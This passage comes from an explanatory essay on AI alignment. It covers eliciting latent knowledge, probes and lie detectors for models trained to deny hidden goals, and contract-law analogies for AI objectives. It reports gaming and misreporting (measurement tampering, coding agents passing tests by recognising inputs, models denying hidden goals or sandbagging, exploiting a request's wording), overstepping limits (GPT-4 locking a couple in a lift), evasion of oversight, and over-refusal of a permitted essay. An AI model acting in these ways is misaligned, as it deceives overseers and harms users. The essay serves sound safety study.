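The theorem implies that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty unless the developers know something else about how their training chooses between agents. Friedl and colleagues make a broader claim in their abstract, that no feedback-based strategy that "depends only on agent behaviour" can produce an honest agent with certainty. But a strategy could depend only on behaviour and still have a known tendency to find honest agents first. The theorem would not apply to that strategy because it would not be indifferent.

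The proof relies mainly on indifference. Once two agents score equally well and training may produce either, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The theorem is still useful because it shows what a solution has to add. It doesn't estimate how likely the bad outcome is, and it doesn't cover an evaluator that makes no mistakes under any conditions. It also assumes that the developers and the agent use the same variables, which excludes the case where the AI's model has no variable for the diamond.

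Training could be designed to favour the direct translator. A preference for simple reporters might do the opposite, because translating from a huge and complicated predictor may be complicated too. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another approach, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The human simulator answers "yes" for both a real diamond and a convincing fake, while the direct translator distinguishes them. But a reporter could also vary its answers at random. If people would give a 1% chance that a diamond on camera is fake, it could answer "no" in a random 1% of cases, regardless of which diamonds are fake.

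*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under several levels of oversight, from poor to good, and telling it which level applies. The hope is that, once deployed, the model will act as if an ideal evaluator were checking its work. This might work if the model learns that better evaluators are closer to the truth. It might instead learn to imitate an extremely careful person, which would make it another human simulator.

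### Catching an AI that fools its instruments

The other option is to examine the model's internals. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested this on four text datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. One dataset represents the vault as short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list called the vault. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few commands, and three measurements check the shine, hardness and printed name of the contents. In one program the robber takes the diamond, but a rock passes the hardness check and altered code fakes the other two results.

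Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which some successes are fake. The researchers trained models to predict the measurements without giving them the true outcomes for the untrusted part. They then tried to separate real successes from fake ones, mostly with *probes*, small classifiers that take as input a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

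One technique uses tampering that only partly succeeds. If the robber fools two checks but not the third, the measurements disagree. The researchers trained a probe to recognise such cases, then applied it to cases where every check had passed. The probe beat simple baselines on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, where the task is to judge whether a program is correct and which is closest to everyday practice, no technique improved on the simplest baselines.

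On the diamond programs, four techniques did much better than the baselines. According to the paper's discussion, they almost matched a probe trained on the true answers, but according to its account of the results, none came close. No model in the study was trained to avoid detection. An AI whose tampering always succeeded would leave no mixed results for the probe to learn from.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explores a related way to distinguish cases where the predictor expects the diamond to stay from cases where it expects only the appearance of a diamond. In trusted cases, the sensors agree because the diamond is there. If they agree for some other reason in a new case, overseers can refuse the plan without knowing that reason. But they might also refuse a good plan that protects the diamond in an unfamiliar way.

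### Reading a model's beliefs

More recent experiments look for beliefs that language models hold but deny. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model answered as if it knew the user was a woman. In every setting, the most effective methods involved writing the beginning of an answer and letting the model finish it, which often revealed the secret without any need to read the model's internals.

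A model trained to make a false statement may not be lying, because it may have come to believe the statement or may just be repeating it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found little evidence that seven existing families of such models held the hidden beliefs they were supposed to have. The researchers trained 13 new models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine word endings in a French translation, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

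Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, for which guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Models prompted to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Two probes and a classifier that uses the model's answer probabilities | 0.81–0.85 | 0.50–0.65 |
| A language model that reads the written reasoning | Not included in this range | 0.82 |

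The second detector had an advantage, since Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. They also point out that such tests can include only lies that are detectable somehow, because researchers need some way of detecting a lie to show that a model believes the opposite of what it says. They conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several, but cannot support claims such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

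Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts a fact the model should know, usually one given earlier in the transcript. They trained larger probes on about 153,000 of the transcripts and tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer. Guessing scores 50%.

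| What the model denied | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five of the eight hidden goals | 90.4–99.7% |
| Believing that the user is male | 83% |
| Believing that the user is female | 81% |
| Deliberately underperforming in maths | 63% |
| The same, with an example of the behaviour in the transcript | 93% |

In one comparison, two models each denied having a particular goal, and only one denial was true. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. No reader could have used the text to tell the models apart, but the probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 99.5%, which meets the goal of ELK, at least in a small case.

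But asking the model worked about as well as the probe. The researchers added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no". This method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. The researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning, so the results may not extend to beliefs that a model never writes down. Their scores aren't directly comparable with those of Cooney and colleagues, who used a different measure.

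Probes had a clearer advantage in catching agents that carried out a hidden task alongside their assigned one. On a set of such tasks called SHADE-Arena, the best probe scored 98.7% and the best monitor that read only the agent's actions scored 97.7%. The difference matters when overseers can tolerate few false alarms. When both flagged 1% of innocent steps, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen3.5 model's harmful steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did. The researchers had instructed the agents to pursue the hidden tasks, so these results don't show how well probes would catch an agent that chose its own hidden task.

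The result that fits worst with the idea of "the model's belief" came from a model that promoted a fictional company, Bird Labs, only to paying customers. The probe detected its denials to those customers almost perfectly. When a free user asked the same question, the AUROC fell to 75%, and the probe detected only 2% of the denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users doesn't believe it has the goal. An auditor who happened to talk to that persona could get a clean result and miss the goal.

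### What is a probe tracking?

The problem of the two reporters can also arise with probes. When a model is instructed to answer correctly, the correct answer is also the prescribed one, so a probe trained only on such cases could be tracking either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes trained this way tracked the truth in a network's middle layers but gave inverted readings in later ones when the model had to deceive. It recommends training on both honest and deceptive cases where labelled examples exist.

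*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separated truth from expectation by telling a model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement became the unexpected one. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on this test and on lies meant to please the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on all of them. More varied examples rule out more wrong explanations, but possibly not the ones that matter in situations the examples leave out. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

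These tests also require researchers to know the correct answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. The paper's test discards every question that the assistant answers incorrectly. That is a sensible way to check a probe, but the diamond's owner needs it to work when nobody can check the answer.

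Other tools try to describe activations in words. *Activation oracles* are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training on a model with a secret can make the oracle miss that secret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses no human labels, so its system can't copy mistakes from them. One part of the system describes the activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. But a description can be good enough for reconstruction and still mislead a human reader.

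### Can easy examples settle the hard cases?

Some critics of ELK argue that no automatic method could safely extend a concept from a finite set of easy examples to every hard case, because the examples don't contain the necessary information. Suppose a method produces a reporter that never says "yes" when the answer is "no", and that correctly says "yes" in at least one case outside the examples. People could add that case to the examples and run the method again. If every run yielded another case, the method would eventually reach cases where people haven't decided what their own words should mean.

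For example, a surgical robot might turn a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog couldn't digest any food on Earth, so it would starve. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. So whether a concept still applies after mirroring depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds, and the answers to a set of easy factual questions won't necessarily reveal that.

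The obvious reply is that borderline cases need no answer, because the reporter can say "ambiguous" and the AI can choose a plan that keeps the diamond safe in the ordinary sense. Christiano and colleagues also exclude borderline cases from their version of the problem. The argument from repetition has a gap too, because each round might add less than the one before. If the examples cover 50% of cases, the first round adds 10 percentage points, and each later round adds half as much as the last, the total never exceeds 70%. The critics acknowledge that they have no formal proof of impossibility.

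They respond that the reporter would still have to recognise which cases are borderline. Reflecting a dog into its mirror image is fatal, while rotating it does no harm. But someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see a healthy dog in both cases and would have no reason to call either ambiguous.

This is a difficulty, but the examples needn't be the only source of information. A predictor trained on a large amount of human writing has probably learned that dogs need to eat and that their owners want them to live. The examples can't ensure that the reporter uses this knowledge, just as they couldn't rule out the human simulator. Even an honest reporter might answer "yes" when asked whether the dog's organs were healthy. It would reveal the problem if asked whether the dog could eat, but someone would have to think of that question.

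## Which safeguards used in contracts would work for an AI's objective?

Safeguards that people can apply before an AI acts, such as testing a rule on hypothetical cases, are the most promising. Those that settle disputes afterwards are weaker because they assume a judge can find out what happened and money can repair the damage. Contract failures also match AI failures only in part. In the table, a pairing is close if the two failures come about in the same way.

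| Failure | Contract case | Closest AI counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong referent | Aon bought protection on the Republic of the Philippines, not on GSIS | The CoinRun agent learned to reach the end of the level, not the coin | Loose: anyone could read which borrower the swap named, but the agent's learned goal was not written anywhere |
| Engineered trigger | GSO arranged for Hovnanian to miss a payment | A coding agent writes code that recognises the test's input | Close: both meet the written condition without what it normally indicates |
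| Vanished object | Greece exchanged its old bonds before the auction | An agent's new model of physics has no variable for carbon | Loose: the bonds ceased to exist, but the carbon is still there and only the agent's description has changed |
| Captured adjudicator | Committee members and token holders can vote on contracts they hold | An AI learns to report whatever its overseers would believe | Loose: a voter may have a motive to be wrong, while an overseer may want the truth but lack the evidence |
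| Unforeseen exception | The 2003 definitions did not expressly cover the seizure of SNS Bank's bonds | The nurses never said whether a dock without power counts | Close: the author had not considered the case |

Both close pairings start with a written condition, so better wording can help. In the loose pairings, the problem is mostly what the AI has learned or what its overseers can observe, and wording alone can't fix either.

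### Opponents, courts and shared concepts

Two parties with opposing interests normally read a contract before they sign it, and each has a reason to look for gaps that could cost it money. Someone who writes an objective for an AI usually has no opponent to do this, though the AI may find the gaps later. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave language models a goal that conflicted with a user's request. For example, a model had to keep as many gold rings as possible but also comply when a user asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one item in 318 of 480 trials, although when asked separately it always recognised that the user wanted more than one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than one. These are older models and the researchers created the conflict, so the result shows only that a model can understand a request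 and still exploit its wording.

Contract law also mostly remedies harm after it happens. Judge Swain let the Hovnanian deal go ahead because money could compensate Solus later. But no payment can restore a patient's only medical record after an agent deletes it, and an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone reviews it.

The parties to a contract also share most of their concepts. Aon and SG disagreed about whether GSIS counted as the Republic, but both knew what a bond was. An AI with its own ontology may have no matching concept.

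### Objectives as incomplete contracts

In economics, a *complete contingent contract* sets out what an agent earns for every action in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that designers can't write a complete reward function, just as lawyers can't write such a contract. People can't think of every situation, and covering the ones they do think of takes a lot of work. Some things that matter are impossible to measure or verify. Designers may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where a complete reward function would have to correctly score every possible answer to every possible prompt.

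People manage with incomplete contracts because outside norms fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker who earns a fixed amount for each box carried across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot with the same written terms has no such reason to avoid the vase.

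They conclude that an aligned AI will have to predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against them. They don't want designers to build in a fixed list of norms, because breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgent medical equipment and wrong if the vase is sacred.

Condemnation is another proxy, so a robot that learns to avoid it could hide the broken pieces. To prevent this, the penalty would have to depend on what people would think if they knew everything the robot had done, but overseers often can't observe all of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that fines and lost business would transfer to AI, and look instead for an artificial counterpart to guilt.

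*What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, by Carlier and Davidson, questions the economic side of such comparisons, though it doesn't discuss the 2018 paper. Economists who model delegation usually assume that someone can enforce the contract and that the employer knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the employer's reasoning is more limited than the agent's. A commenter replied that an AI's "contract" is its own motivation, so no court needs to enforce it. That is true only if training produces the motivation the designer intended, and in CoinRun it did not. These objections weaken the case for borrowing economists' formal results, but the point about the vase doesn't depend on those results.

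If an employer can measure only part of a job, a strong reward for that part draws effort away from the rest. In 1991 the economists Holmström and Milgrom used the example of teachers, for whom a fixed salary may be better than pay based on test scores. Similarly, a weaker reward for passing visible tests might give a coding agent less reason to write code just to pass them.

### Can language models supply the missing terms?

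The box-moving robot of 2018 had no source of norms, but language models have learned a lot about what people usually agree to. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a negotiated term, and asked language models, experienced lawyers and lay people to predict it from the rest. The models were right 88% of the time, the lawyers 59%, and the lay people about half. Guessing would be right roughly a quarter of the time.

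The models were nearly always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two thirds of the models' success to general expectations about deals and one third to the wording of the particular contract. Such a model could probably supply the missing term about the vase. It would be less reliable for a user who wants something most people don't, and who is also especially likely to end up with a lookalike.

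The hidden terms had right answers because the parties had written them, but a real gap may have no right answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises this problem in discussing Kevin Newsom, an American judge who used a language model to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Asking the model assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) disputes the second assumption. It compares models' answers to 138 insurance questions with people's and concludes that large-scale pretraining is not enough to prepare models to judge ordinary meaning.

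Even a model that finds the right term may not follow it, as Llama's handling of the gold rings shows.

### Shared standard definitions

Standard definitions help if everyone who applies them interprets them the same way. In the swap market, specialists interpret ISDA's definitions and a committee settles most disputes. AI developers have published rules for their models' behaviour, but models often give different answers about what those rules require.

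*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether the answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Unanimity is a demanding standard, because five models that each independently departed from a common answer 13% of the time would fail to meet it in half of all cases. Still, for two of the rules, the models disagreed in over 85% of conversations.

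Clearer wording reduced disagreement. He and colleagues had a program rewrite five contested rules, then asked one model to apply each version using 12 methods of interpretation. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all 12 readings agree and 1 when they split evenly between yes and no. Across 5,000 conversations, average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

But the new wording can change what the rule requires. One original rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. The revision says only that they must not "promote or condone" it. This removes the duty to oppose cruelty, yet most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Readers could argue about whether a soup recipe satisfies the original, but it clearly satisfies the revision. A rule that every answer satisfies would produce no disagreement.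 He and colleagues accept that their method doesn't guarantee what the rule's author intended.

### Several independent triggers

A credit default swap typically pays if *any* of several credit events occurs, which widens the set of outcomes that count as YES. To exclude outcomes that only look like success, a designer would instead require *all* of several signs of success. This works well if the signs fail independently.

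Suppose three instruments each wrongly report success in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong once in a million cases. If half of each instrument's errors come from a cause that affects all three, they are wrong together in at least 0.5% of cases, or 5,000 times as often. An agent that searches for plans under which all three instruments report success can itself be that common cause.

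AI checkers can also share mistakes. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four language models which conditions in a set of rules a fixed program could check without judgement. On regulatory texts, where the models tended to err in opposite directions, they were right about 97% of the conditions that all four classified as checkable. On the rules for a working credit agent, all four classified 41 of 73 conditions as checkable and were wrong about seven of the 41.

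One rule forbade the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer had given it. The consent field in the record can't show whether the agent followed this rule, because the agent fills in that field. Rhodes's system therefore accepts a check only if it uses records that the agent cannot write. Designers could apply the same principle to signs of success, but someone has to know which records the agent can alter.

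### Tests of cause or purpose

To apply ISDA's credit deterioration requirement, the committee must be able to find out why a borrower missed a payment. A borrower can keep its arrangements secret, but developers can record everything an AI does. They can also copy the AI and run it again under changed conditions, which no court can do with a company. If an agent's code passes the original tests but fails when the inputs are changed, the agent probably wrote it specifically to pass those tests. Reruns are less informative if the agent behaves differently when it suspects it is being checked.

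Testing whether an outcome fits a rule's purpose requires someone to say what that purpose was. Courts have long disagreed about how much weight to give a law's wording and how much to give its aims. The five models that He and colleagues tested generally favoured broad readings based on a rule's purpose, but not for every rule. Telling all five which method of interpretation to use generally reduced disagreement on the most contested rules, although some methods helped only with particular rules.

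Interpreting a rule by its purpose is not always safer. In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4 that it controlled a lift and had to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. When a couple wanted to go out during a virus lockdown, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to protect them.

### Worked hypotheticals agreed in advance

Parties can agree before signing how their contract would apply to a list of invented cases. This assumes that everyone will apply those examples to new cases in the same way. Rhodes tested the idea by adding a decision procedure and worked examples to the instructions for the four models. At least one model had disagreed on 65% of conditions from the EU's AI Act, and that share fell by 31 percentage points.

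Accuracy improved much less than agreement. On 71 regulatory conditions, the models disagreed under the old instructions but were unanimous under the new ones. Their unanimous answer was right 58% of the time, compared with 49% for a majority vote under the old instructions and 75% for answering "checkable" every time. With eight different but equally correct examples, the models became unanimous on a partly different set of conditions and were right 76% of the time. These percentages are uncertain because a language model supplied most of the "right" answers. Rhodes also asked what kind of rule each condition was, rather than which events it covered. Still, the results give drafters a reason to try more than one set of examples.

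AI developers can test far more hypotheticals than a lawyer could. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between two values. They had Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 judge answers from five OpenAI models, including o3 itself, against OpenAI's published specification. A majority of the judges found fault with all five answers in 9.7% of the cases where the five models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least. Disagreement between models is therefore an easy way to find passages that need another example.

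It misses cases in which every model makes the same choice. For example, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this refusal a breach of a specification that puts no topic off limits.

### Neutral adjudication

Neutral judges can interpret the same rule differently, even when they are language models with no financial stake in a swap. The three models that Zhang and colleagues used as judges agreed with one another on 68–77% of 5,000 answers, compared with the 51–54% expected by chance. OpenAI's o3 judged some of its own answers, but it found fault about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The requests were meant to be difficult, and most disagreements came from different interpretations rather than oversights. For example, when a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, o3 accepted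 the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet considered the omission itself inaccurate.

Favouritism may be a smaller problem. *SpecEval* (2025) had models from several developers judge how well their own developer's models followed its guidelines, and found a gap of nearly 20% between developers' scores. Averaging the verdicts of three companies' models gave similar scores, so if the judges were too lenient, they were all lenient in much the same way.

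A neutral judge may also lack the facts. The theorem on eliciting latent knowledge assumes that the evaluator is honestly trying to be right, but even then the AI may learn to repeat the evaluator's mistakes. Courts deal with part of this problem by requiring officials to justify their decisions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring legally valid justifications from AI systems too, but acknowledges that current methods for explaining a model's output are often unreliable. A judge would need to check the justification against evidence that the AI did not produce.

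### Cancelling or pausing when a case is unclear

When Kalshi could not decide on an answer, it settled at the last traded price, which gave both sides something. An AI system can stop and ask instead. Kolt and colleagues point out that people who act for others sometimes have a legal duty to seek clarification.

Whether an AI should ask a question depends on how long the question takes to answer and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a nurse needs one minute to answer, and a mistake takes ten hours to fix. If the answer would prevent the mistake, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 600. For irreversible harm, the threshold should be lower. Pausing must also be safe, which it may not be for a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

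Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI's willingness to ask for guidance could help reveal whether it shares its designer's goals, because a badly aligned AI loses more by being corrected. They add that such an AI could hide this by asking about harmless choices and making the important ones without asking. Fixed rules for when to ask would leave it less discretion. Rhodes's system, for instance, passes a condition to a judge whenever a needed record is missing or the check crashes. The system is cautious enough that it approved automatic checks for only 20 of the credit agent's 73 conditions.

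A fallback also fails if the AI cannot detect that a case is unclear, as with the hospital robot at its dead dock.
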